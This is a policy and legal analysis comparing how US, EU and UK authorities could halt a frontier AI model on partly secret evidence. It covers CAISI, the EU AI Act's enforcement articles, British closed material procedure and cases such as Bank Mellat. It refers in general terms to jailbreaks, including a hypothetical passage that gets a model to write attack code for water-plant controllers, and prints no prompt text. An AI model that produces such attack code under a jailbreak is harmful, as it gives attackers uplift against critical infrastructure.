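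On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued for publication because outside researchers and companies build on what CAISI finds.

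The US centre for AI safety seems to have stopped publishing research on American models but not on Chinese ones. In November an Associated Press story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists publications on three Chinese models from after the reported instruction to stop. One is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British government's testers. The site lists few reports on American models from earlier years either, so it is hard to tell how much the public lost.

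The reports on Chinese models suggest what a government can safely publish. In July, NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models whose weights are public. Readers can understand that comparison without seeing a working prompt. NIST added that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. If it is safe to publish this finding about a model whose developer can't recall it, it should be safe to publish a similar one about an American model that the developer can fix. The best objection is that American models are more capable, so an attacker gains more from learning which of them has the weakest safeguards. This might justify waiting to publish until there is a fix, but it hardly justifies withholding the finding permanently.

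Officials have since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide, on which the center asked for public comment on 24 November. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, compared with the tools they already have. Anthropic and the government disagreed about uplift in June, and an agreed way of measuring it would have helped.

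It is less clear whether the centre could act as a neutral tester. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. This weakens CNAS's proposal to have CAISI and the NSA reproduce jailbreaks, because a developer in a dispute with the White House will not be very reassured by the centre's results.

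### Criticism and bills in Congress

After Fable's return, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes licensing, argued that the American arrangement was in some ways worse than a formal licensing regime. A regime set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasoning and allow an appeal. The Cato Institute wrote that under the current arrangement, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

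The Cato Institute also concluded that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had cooperated before the launch. If anything, it suggests that cooperating doesn't protect a developer, which weakens the incentive to take part.

The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, pointed out in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the order does not settle what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if they and the developer disagree about how serious a flaw is. A developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of a backlash. The center also doubted that the agencies had enough staff for the work, since CISA had lost a third of its employees. Like the Cato Institute, it wanted Congress to write the rules.

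In July, a group in the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would let the government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

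The administration has meanwhile relied on promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits at the end of September. An audit might catch a weak safeguard early, but a moral commitment by developers does not require the government to explain why it halted a model.

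### How the EU can stop a model

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which are models such as Claude or GPT that can do many kinds of task. It does this through its AI Office. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but most of the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began a year later, so it could not have used them on Fable 5 in June. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus. These mainly concerned matters such as the timetable for high-risk uses of AI, and left the articles on halting a general-purpose model unchanged.

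The heaviest duties under the EU AI Act apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer may contest this, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in this group. The NSA keeps the equivalent American threshold classified. Publishing the EU threshold gives nothing away, because the amount of arithmetic is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A threshold based on hacking tests would be more accurate but also more sensitive, so the NSA would have more reason to keep one secret.

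The tester in the invented case might have started by sending her 200-word passage to the EU's scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI developers and whose declarations of interests are public. If the panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to take any particular action, but it means that people outside the agency have looked at the finding.

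Under Article 91, the Commission can then ask the developer for documents, such as records of its safety tests. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants, and set a deadline. The developer can probably work out from the request roughly what the Commission suspects.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a seat. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code. The experts could run the tester's passage, vary it, and try the same requests on weaker models. That would come close to independent reproduction, although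 the Commission chooses the experts and doesn't have to appoint any.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request safety fixes, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the Act sets this explicit standard of evidence only for the milder measure. A court would probably narrow the gap, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, but the wording of Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to test a model before asking for its withdrawal.

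Although this is called a "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. A company could therefore keep a model running for some time while it argued, whereas Lutnick could threaten criminal penalties from the first evening.

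Many disputes would probably end earlier, in a "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic received no such assurance in return for its commitments to Lutnick.

The EU's definition of systemic risk would also have mattered in a dispute like the one over Fable. Under the Act, the risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. US officials were free to ignore Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, but in the EU that comparison would be relevant to whether there was a systemic risk for the Commission to act on.

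### The right to reasons and a hearing

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which lawmakers wrote for products such as toys and machinery. Officials must state the "exact grounds" for any measure, notify the company of it without delay, and explain how to challenge it and by what deadline.

Officials must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. If a hearing on Fable 5 had opened on 12 June, it would have run until 26 June at the earliest, four days before Lutnick lifted the last of his controls. This is much too slow for a working attack on water plants. Officials may therefore skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

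It is unclear how much detail "exact grounds" requires. For a faulty toy, the grounds might be that a part breaks off and could choke a child, and there is no harm in telling the manufacturer which part. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be the passage itself, or at least a description good enough for the developer to find it in its logs. A notice that mentioned only "national security" would almost certainly not be enough. But Article 18 does not address evidence that is dangerous to write down, and the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little practice to go by.

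Article 78 requires people who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, source code, classified information, and information related to public or national security. This lets the Commission keep the tester's passage from the public, and the Act doesn't require it to publish its reasons for a halt. The article was not designed to keep evidence from the developer. If part of the case came from a member state's intelligence service, the duty to protect classified information would conflict with the duty to state exact grounds, and the Act doesn't settle which duty takes priority. EU judges would have to decide, probably by applying the disclosure standard they developed in sanctions cases.

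The confidentiality rule probably would not stop a developer from passing on the evidence against its model either, because the rule mainly covers information that officials and their experts obtain in their work. A developer that received a jailbreak from the Commission might be free to show it to an outsider, as Anthropic did with Amazon's report, unless it had signed a separate agreement with the Commission.

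A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a halt, normally within two months. The court might refuse to hear a case against a mere "request", but it would probably accept one because the request carries the threat of a fine. The halt stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer needs a plausible legal argument and must show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious harm. The judges can commission an expert report if they need to know whether a jailbreak works. A full case often takes more than a year, by which time the model would be obsolete, so the application for a suspension would matter more to most developers than the final ruling.

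### The same questions in Washington and Brussels

| Question | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What must officials tell the developer? | Nothing; they share assessments "as appropriate" | The exact grounds of a measure and how to challenge it |
| What may they withhold? | The benchmarks, the threshold and the results | Sensitive material from the public; how much from the developer is unsettled |
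| Who outside the agency can test the evidence? | Nobody has a right to | Independent experts, if the Commission appoints them, and the EU courts |
| How fast can officials act? | Up to 30 days of testing before release, with no power to halt | After at least ten working days, or at once if the matter is urgent |

The American column describes a system for testing models. To halt one, the government would still have to use another law, such as the export statute, under which Lutnick acted within a day. A developer therefore cannot tell from the executive order how a halt would work.

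The urgency exception gives the Commission much of the same speed. If it had received Amazon's report on a Friday morning, it could probably have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that evening. Anthropic would have had a right to the exact grounds in writing with the request, and to a hearing soon afterwards where it could have presented its comparison with weaker models. These rights would not have slowed the Commission on the first day, but it would have needed someone ready to defend its case within a week or two.

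## The UK's closed material procedure and special advocates

The EU's AI Act leaves judges to settle what happens when officials hold evidence that they can't show to the developer. British judges have had written rules for this since 2013, when the Justice and Security Act allowed courts to decide civil cases partly on closed material, which one party can't see. A special advocate argues for that party in the closed hearings. Many of the cases involve terrorism suspects, former detainees or Afghans seeking refuge in Britain, but a few companies have also had to challenge national-security orders this way.

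### From deportation hearings to ordinary courts

The special advocate came from deportation law. In 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security. Chahal could not appeal to a court. He could put his case to a panel of advisers, but he had no lawyer there and knew only the outline of the allegations. The Home Secretary could ignore the panel's advice. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this process was not enough. It noted that Canada protected its secrets and still gave people in Chahal's position a measure of justice, by having a security-cleared lawyer question the government's witnesses while the person was excluded. Parliament borrowed the idea in 1997 for a new tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears deportation appeals that involve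 national security.

Ministers later wanted the same arrangement in ordinary lawsuits. Former Guantánamo Bay detainees, among them Bisher Al Rawi, sued the government and its intelligence agencies over their alleged part in the detainees' mistreatment, and the government asked to defend itself with closed evidence. The UK Supreme Court refused in 2011, holding that only Parliament could allow this in a claim for damages. That left the government with public-interest immunity, under which a judge keeps a sensitive document out of the case so neither side can use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they might have defeated. They argued that for some claims the alternative to closed hearings was "no justice at all", as Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, recounts in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*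 (2022).

### A case from start to finish

Suppose a British minister halted the model in the invented case because of the tester's 200-word passage. The developer could ask the High Court to quash the order through an ordinary judicial review, in which a judge decides whether an official acted lawfully. The minister would then ask for a declaration under section 6 of the Act, which would make it possible to use closed evidence. Any party may request a declaration, and a judge can make one without a request, but nearly all requests come from the government's side.

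Before making a declaration, the judge must be satisfied that two conditions hold. First, the normal rules would oblige a party to disclose sensitive material, or would do so but for public-interest immunity or a similar bar. Second, a declaration would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice in the proceedings". The minister can use a selection of the material to prove both. The developer could object, but an argument that secret hearings are unfair would fail, because judges treat that as a question Parliament has settled. In *R (Sarkandi) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), people whom Britain had proposed for EU sanctions challenged a declaration in the Court of Appeal and lost. A judge may refuse a declaration even when both conditions hold, but Ouseley found no case in which a judge had done so.

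The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, and often two. Officials first run a "taint check", which can take weeks, to see whether the advocate knows something from an earlier secret case that they might accidentally reveal to the new client.

The special advocate can talk freely with the developer and its lawyers until the government hands over the closed material. Then "the shutters come down", as Ouseley puts it. The developer therefore has to give its instructions without knowing what they need to cover. It would do well to explain how its filters work, what its logs record, which accounts have weaker safeguards, and which rival models write the same code. If there are two special advocates, the government can give the material to one while the other keeps talking to the developer. Once an advocate has the material, the developer may still send information, but the advocate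 can do little more than acknowledge it. Any fuller reply needs the court's permission, and the government sees the proposed wording first and can object.

Much of the work that follows is deciding which closed material the developer can see. The government gives all the relevant material to the judge and the special advocate, and gives the developer whatever is harmless to disclose. The special advocate lists further passages that the developer ought to have, the government answers item by item, and the two sides often agree on a redaction or a gist. The High Court's *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) records one such agreement, under which some closed material was summarised in a gist that the claimant could use in public. The judge still had to rule on the rest, and considered the public interest in keeping it secret "extremely high".

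If disclosing an item would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold it, however much it would help the developer, unless the right to a fair trial requires more disclosure. The judge must then consider ordering a gist, though the gist can't contain anything damaging either. Sometimes the special advocate can send the developer an approved question that points to an issue without revealing the secret. If the judge refuses permission to withhold an item, the government may still withhold it, but the judge can then stop the government from relying on it or order the government to concede a point. The government told Ouseley that this had never happened.

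At the main hearing, the judge hears as much of the case as possible in public and then sends the developer and its lawyers out. The special advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses, call evidence and make arguments. The judge then writes an open judgment and a closed one. An intelligence agency checks the draft open judgment, and the special advocate can argue for including more of the closed reasoning in it. Even so, if the developer loses, it may not learn exactly why.

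### Whether a jailbreak is "sensitive material"

The Act defines sensitive material as "material the disclosure of which would be damaging to the interests of national security", but doesn't define national security. The tester's passage would probably qualify, since it would help strangers attack water plants. A jailbreak useful only for credit-card fraud probably would not, because the definition leaves out the prevention of crime, along with economic wellbeing and foreign relations. The minister could keep that jailbreak secret only through public-interest immunity, and would then have to defend the halt without using it as evidence.

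A harder problem is that the passage is sensitive only if the jailbreak works, since publishing a mistaken report would not damage national security. The judge would therefore need at least a provisional view of how much harm the passage makes possible, which is likely to be what the parties dispute. If Moussouris was right about Amazon's finding, the wording that got past Fable's safeguards would never have met the definition. Ouseley found that no case in the Act's first five years had depended on the meaning of national security, but jailbreak cases might.

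Whether disclosure would damage national security also depends on who receives the material. Disclosure to the developer, which needs the passage to fix the model, would not. On a natural reading of the Act, a judge should then refuse to let the minister withhold it from the developer, and keep it from everyone else by sitting in private, which the court rules allow. Courts usually do this through a confidentiality ring, a named group whose members may see protected evidence under binding limits. Ouseley reports that no judge had used one for national-security material under the Act. He gives good reasons: a ring divides lawyers from the client they can't confide in, exposes them to pressure, and forces them to undergo vetting. But most of these reasons assume that the client must never learn the secret, whereas in a jailbreak case the client's own engineers could join the ring.

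### The minimum that the excluded party must know

The Act requires judges to protect national security, but it doesn't let them breach the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. The court accepted that special advocates could make up for some secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions. A hearing was unfair if the open case consisted of general assertions and the judges relied solely or decisively on closed material. Some of the detainees knew enough, because the open case gave details such as the dates and places of meetings. Others didn't, including two who were accused of raising money for terrorists but weren't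 shown the evidence linking the money to terrorism.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling four months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. The case concerned three men under control orders, which let the government restrict a terrorism suspect's movements and contacts on reasonable suspicion alone. The law lords held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to instruct his special advocate, even if revealing this information would cause harm. The government could still keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret. If it thought it was too dangerous to reveal that much about an allegation, it had to stop relying on that allegation and might have to drop the case.

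Lord Phillips, who gave the leading speech, argued that judges often can't be confident that disclosure would make no difference. He added that people resent a process they have no chance of influencing, and that the public should not have to take justice on trust. Lord Hoffmann followed the European court's ruling with regret. He thought it was wrong because in some cases nothing the suspect could say would change the result. His objection has some force when the evidence is, for example, a clear recording of the suspect planning an attack, but less when it is a jailbreak report, since a fact like the tester's use of a research account may seem irrelevant until the developer explains it.

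The courts have not extended this minimum to every case. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. Nobody suggested that he was involved, but his employer, the Home Office, feared that others might put pressure on him. He sued for discrimination, and the Home Office relied partly on closed evidence in its defence. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), all nine Supreme Court judges accepted the closed procedure, and eight held that he wasn't entitled to a gist that would let him instruct his lawyers effectively. His liberty was not at stake, and he was seeking compensation for losing a role that depended on vetting. Lord Kerr dissented because he considered knowing the opposing case basic to a fair trial.

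### Where a halted company would stand

A developer would argue that a halt resembles a control order more than a vetting decision, because the state has severely restricted what the developer can do. Courts have applied the *AF* minimum to asset freezes as well as to limits on personal liberty, and in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* the party seeking a fuller gist was a bank. The government would answer that a company can't be imprisoned and that the developer brought the case. Ouseley notes that judges have commonly held the *AF* minimum not to apply under the 2013 Act when the excluded party is the claimant. This seems a weak reason to give a halted developer less than that minimum, since it is the claimant only because the minister could impose the halt without going to court.

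No fixed rule settles the point. The parties argued over the *AF* minimum in two High Court cases, *R (Amanat Ullah) v National Crime Agency* (2023) and *R (C3) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* describes another 2026 case, about police who took and copied a man's phone, in which the judge placed the earlier rulings on a spectrum. A developer should therefore expect to argue about how much it may be told before it can argue about the jailbreak.

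If the *AF* minimum did apply, a fair gist of the tester's report might state that someone using the public interface had sent automated requests for three days and obtained attack code for water-plant controllers. The developer could search its logs for such a session and dispute what it found. But it would probably find the passage there too, so a gist detailed enough for the developer to answer would also lead it to most of what the minister wanted to keep closed.

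The nearest British precedents for a halt come from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets a minister undo company takeovers. In December 2022 a minister used it to order LetterOne, an investment group, to sell Upp, a small broadband company in East Anglia. Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One's appeal on compensation under A1P1* (2025) names three Russian businessmen under British sanctions among the group's ultimate owners. Before a minister makes such an order, officials provide a written account of the security risk, the possible remedies and the company's arguments. But the minister may leave out of the order anything whose disclosure would harm national security.

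LetterOne accepted that its purchase created a risk. According to the High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), it argued that officials could have used less drastic measures, such as restricted access to Upp's sites and data, independent audits, and government approval of board appointments. It also complained that officials had told it too little about the risk beforehand for it to answer their doubts about these measures. A developer whose model was halted might well make the same complaint if officials rejected its new filter. Special advocates argued for LetterOne in the closed session, but the judge dismissed the claim. *What happened in the first judicial review of the NSI Act?*, a summary by the law firm Greenwoods, says she upheld the fairness of the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected LetterOne's claim for compensation in 2025.

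FTDI Holding challenged another order under the same law and got a ruling much sooner. The dates come from the two judgments, including the High Court's *R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), and from the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

| Step | LetterOne | FTDI Holding |
|---|---|---|
| Minister asks for a declaration | 14 April 2023 | 12 December 2024 |
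| Judge makes the declaration | 29 June 2023 | 16 December 2024 |
| Judge first rules on closed material | 23 February 2024 | 16 January 2025 |
| Main hearing | 9–12 July 2024 | 6–9 May 2025 |
| Judgment | 20 November 2024 | 25 July 2025 |

FTDI's declaration took four days, perhaps because FTDI had also asked for temporary relief. Judges can evidently move fast at the start of a case, but FTDI still waited more than seven months for its judgment, while the whole dispute over Fable lasted less than three weeks.

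### Thirteen years of use

Parliament required a review of the Act after five years, but ministers appointed Ouseley to conduct it nearly three years late. He had chaired the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, so he knew closed hearings well, though as a judge. His terms of reference covered how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist.

Ouseley counted 54 applications for declarations between June 2013 and June 2018, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of them and never revoked one. He saw no evidence that ministers had used national security to hide embarrassment or misconduct, and he had access to closed judgments that outside critics could not read. He concluded that the Act was doing what Parliament intended.

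Ouseley's figures are less useful for judging how often the secret evidence was right. The government won some judicial reviews and lost others, but he gives no overall rate. All but one of the damages claims settled, on confidential terms, and none went to trial. He noticed that the parties tended to settle after they knew what the government would have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything. He thought the procedure had let both sides settle on better information. The government may also have sometimes paid to keep a secret. At least one damages claim has since reached judgment. In a case about wrongful arrest in Northern Ireland, the police applied for a declaration in January 2016, and the court dismissed the claims in 2025.

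The special advocates were more critical. They published their submission on the UK Human Rights Blog, where one of them wrote that it raised serious concerns and listed promises the government had not kept. The government submitted its own evidence but would not let anyone publish it, although nobody had suggested that it contained anything sensitive. One of its proposals, which Ouseley declined to recommend, was to discourage claimants' lawyers from asking for a particular special advocate.

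Ouseley did accept much of what the special advocates told him about resources. In 2012 ministers had promised them a searchable database of closed judgments, so that they could cite earlier rulings as government lawyers did, but it had never come into proper use. The Royal Courts of Justice held a paper library of the judgments, but no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it. Training had almost stopped, and special advocates in Northern Ireland had to travel to a site far from Belfast to read closed files. Special advocates depended mainly on state bodies for such facilities, and these bodies, which included the police and the Ministry of Defence, were often the defendants. The special advocates also called their power to present evidence largely illusory. Ouseley found one case in which they had called expert witnesses, and none in which a non-expert had testified for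 a claimant in closed session.

Ouseley made 20 recommendations. In the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), the government agreed to propose six changes to the court rules. One would let special advocates plead new grounds they found in the closed material, and another would recognise a confidential channel for their messages to the excluded party. The government also promised two databases, better training and an office in Belfast. Ouseley had wanted special advocates to attend settlement talks because only the government's side knows how strong the closed case is. The government refused, saying that these talks deal with open matters and take place in insecure rooms.

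By 2026 some of this had happened. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) for the year to June 2024 lists each case separately, as Ouseley had asked, and confirms that more court staff have the necessary clearance. It came out almost 20 months after that year ended, though Ouseley had said the longest acceptable delay was six months. The report for the following year took just over 11 months and does not mention the databases, the Belfast office or the rule changes. Applications rose to 38 in the year to June 2024, mostly because of claims by Afghans, and fell to 13 the following year.

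One case on the ministry's list involved information that was more like a jailbreak than most intelligence is. In 2022 a defence official accidentally leaked a spreadsheet with the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to come to Britain. When the government found out the next year, it obtained an injunction that stopped the press from reporting the leak or the injunction itself, for fear that the Taliban would look for the list. The judge used the closed procedure to examine that risk and decided in May 2024 to lift the injunction, but the Court of Appeal stayed with the government's assessment and kept it in place. The injunction ended in July 2025, after Paul Rimmer, a retired official whom ministers had asked to reassess the danger, concluded that the list probably added little to what the Taliban already knew. He also thought that the secrecy might have made the list more valuable.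 A new assessment by someone outside the dispute did more to change the outcome than another hearing.

### What the advocate can't know

The best argument for the procedure is that some cases could not go ahead without it. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* quotes Ouseley's statement in an earlier case that it "enables issues which would not otherwise have been fairly triable to be reviewed". This can help the excluded party as well as the government. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, challenged licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. Without evidence to the contrary, the judges would have presumed that officials had followed the law. That evidence was in the closed material, and public-interest immunity would almost certainly have excluded it from the case.

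That victory depended on what officials had written in their own files, which a good special advocate can find without the client's help. Critics of the procedure worry more about cases that depend on something only the client knows. In the invented case, the closed file might show that the tester used a research account. The special advocate would have no reason to think this important unless the developer had mentioned, before the two were barred from communicating, that research accounts have weaker safeguards. The advocate could ask an expert to run the passage, but the minister had switched off the model and only the developer could restore access. Running the passage would also record it in the developer's logs.

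The critics seem to have the stronger argument when the secret evidence is a jailbreak. Ouseley's defence is convincing when the only alternative is to drop the evidence, but a court can usually show a jailbreak to the developer without harming anyone. The defence is much stronger for the other kind of secret in the Fable dispute, intelligence about who had gained access to Mythos. A special advocate could at least ask how reliable the source was and whether officials had considered other explanations.

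### Contact after disclosure: Canada's version

Britain took the idea of special advocates from Canada, where a committee reviewed the work of the intelligence service. The committee's lawyers could read the secret file and then question the person concerned, taking care not to reveal what was in it. When Canada later moved most of these deportation cases to the Federal Court, nobody took on that role. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the arrangement because a judge could approve a person's removal on secret evidence that no one had challenged on his behalf. Canada's Parliament added special advocates the next year. In 2009 a judge ordered the government to disclose more of its case against Adil Charkaoui. The government withdrew the evidence instead, and the case collapsed.

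In both Canada and Britain, a special advocate who has read the closed material needs a judge's permission to speak to the person about the case. Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom the Canadian government accused of links to terrorism, argued that this was unfair. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the law and the finding against him, but told judges to be liberal in granting permission and to refuse it only if the government proves a real, not speculative, risk of harmful disclosure. The court also held that the person must always receive enough information to give meaningful instructions. English judges, by contrast, start from a duty to prevent any damaging disclosure, and Ouseley reports that special advocates do not routinely get permission even to advise on the merits of an appeal.

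Under the Canadian approach, the special advocate in the invented case could probably go back to the developer and ask which accounts had weaker safeguards in the month before the halt, and whether the company had changed its filters since then. Neither question would reveal any of the passage, and the answers might show that the public never had access to the version of the model that failed.

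## Bank Mellat: a company shut out of a market on partly secret evidence

Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, lost access to a whole market over a weekend. Its case is closer to what happened to Anthropic than those of LetterOne and FTDI, which had to sell companies they had bought. On Friday, 9 October 2009, the British Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop dealing with the bank and with an Iranian shipping line from 10:30 the following Monday morning. The bank had no warning and no chance to reply. Ministers linked it to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and kept part of their evidence secret.

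Much of Bank Mellat's foreign business consisted of letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) puts these at about $11 billion in the year before the order, a quarter of them for business that passed through the United Kingdom. Bank Mellat estimated that it was losing $25 million a year in revenue. It also could not withdraw €183 million from its part-owned London subsidiary.

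The Treasury acted under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which lets it cut off a company if it reasonably believes that another country's nuclear weapons work poses a significant risk to British interests. Such an order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and after a year even if it does. The Act has its own rules for closed hearings, so the government did not have to wait for the 2013 law.

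### What the Treasury disclosed, and when

Ministers told Parliament that Bank Mellat had served "a UN listed organisation" but did not name it. Parliament finished approving the order on 2 November. The bank sued on 20 November, but the Treasury did not tell the bank's solicitors which customers it meant until 3 December. The judge, Mr Justice Mitting, later made the Treasury disclose some of the material it had wanted to keep closed.

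The disclosed case rested on three allegations. The first was that Bank Mellat had kept accounts for Novin, a company that moved money for Iran's atomic energy organisation. The second was that it had served Doostan, a trading company linked to the weapons programmes, and the third was that it had served two officials of a state aerospace body that ran missile work.

Mitting heard the case in two days, partly in closed session with special advocates, and gave an open and a closed judgment in June 2010. He accepted that Novin and Doostan had helped the weapons programmes. But he also found that the bank conscientiously avoided serving anyone on the UN's list and had wound down its dealings with Novin once the UN listed the company. It had looked into Doostan's accounts and found nothing suspicious. The officials' names were so common in Iran that the bank could not find the men in its records,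 and Mitting was not satisfied that they had been customers. The Iranian state voted only a fifth of the bank's shares, though the Treasury had believed that the state controlled the bank.

He upheld the order anyway. A bank that issues a letter of credit sees only documents, so a buyer can describe weapons parts as innocent goods, and even a careful bank might pay for them. The Court of Appeal agreed with him, though one of its three judges thought the Treasury should have heard the bank first.

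### Twenty minutes in closed session

The Supreme Court heard the appeal in March 2013 and gave two judgments in June. Its nine judges split on every main question.

| Question | Answer | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Supreme Court hold a closed hearing? | Yes, 6–3 | Hope, Kerr, Reed |
| Should it hold one in this appeal? | Yes, 5–4 | Hope, Kerr, Reed, Dyson |
| Did the Treasury have to hear the bank before making the order? | Yes, 6–3 | Hope, Reed, Carnwath |
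| Was it irrational and disproportionate to single out this bank? | Yes, 5–4 | Hope, Reed, Neuberger, Dyson |

The 2008 Act provided for closed hearings in the lower courts but did not mention the Supreme Court. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013), Lord Neuberger, the UK Supreme Court's president, concluded that the court could hold closed hearings too. He reasoned that Parliament had allowed appeals to the court from "any" judgment of the Court of Appeal, that some of those judgments would be partly secret, and that the court could hardly review them without reading the secret parts. The dissenters answered that Parliament must use clear words to take away a party's right to know the case against it.

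Even the judges who thought they had the power to hold a closed hearing doubted that they needed one. The Treasury wanted them to read Mitting's closed judgment. The special advocates, who had read it, thought this unnecessary, and Mitting's open judgment cited it only for findings that the bank no longer disputed. Lord Hope recounts that the judges repeatedly asked the Treasury's barrister for just the general subject of one secret passage, and that he declined to tell them. A bare majority agreed to the closed hearing, with "real misgivings", because the barrister had told them that it could change the result and they were thinking of ruling against the Treasury.

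The hearing lasted about 20 minutes. Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that there had been "no point in our seeing the closed judgment", because nothing in it could have affected the outcome. Lord Hope called the Treasury's request a misuse of the procedure, and Lord Kerr thought the result predictable. Under the *AF* minimum, a secret point could have decided the case against the bank only if the bank already had the gist of it.

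Judges can't tell whether secret evidence matters without reading it, so a government has a good chance of getting a closed hearing just by insisting that it does. Lord Neuberger tried to make this harder by advising appeal courts to resist such requests. He told lawyers to make them only when strictly necessary and to give convincing reasons in open court. Before the court goes into closed session, the parties should try to agree on a gist of the evidence, or discuss the document in open court without revealing its contents. A trial judge who relies on closed evidence should openly identify every conclusion that depends on it.

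Most of this advice would also work when the secret evidence is a jailbreak. Lawyers could call the jailbreak text "the passage" and argue in public about how many kinds of request it unlocks, without anyone reading it aloud.

### Whether the Treasury had to hear the bank first

Lord Sumption wrote the main judgment on the order itself. He traced the duty to give notice to an 1863 case in which a London board with the power to demolish buildings had used it without warning. Officials may still act without notice if a warning would expose secret intelligence or could help the target escape, as a money launderer might by moving funds.

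The Treasury relied on both exceptions. It argued that a warning would have let Bank Mellat reroute its business, but Mitting had pointed out that the bank could do that just as easily after the order. It also argued that it could not consult the bank about secret evidence. Lord Sumption replied that the Treasury had given the bank a gist of it during the lawsuit and could have given it the same one before the order.

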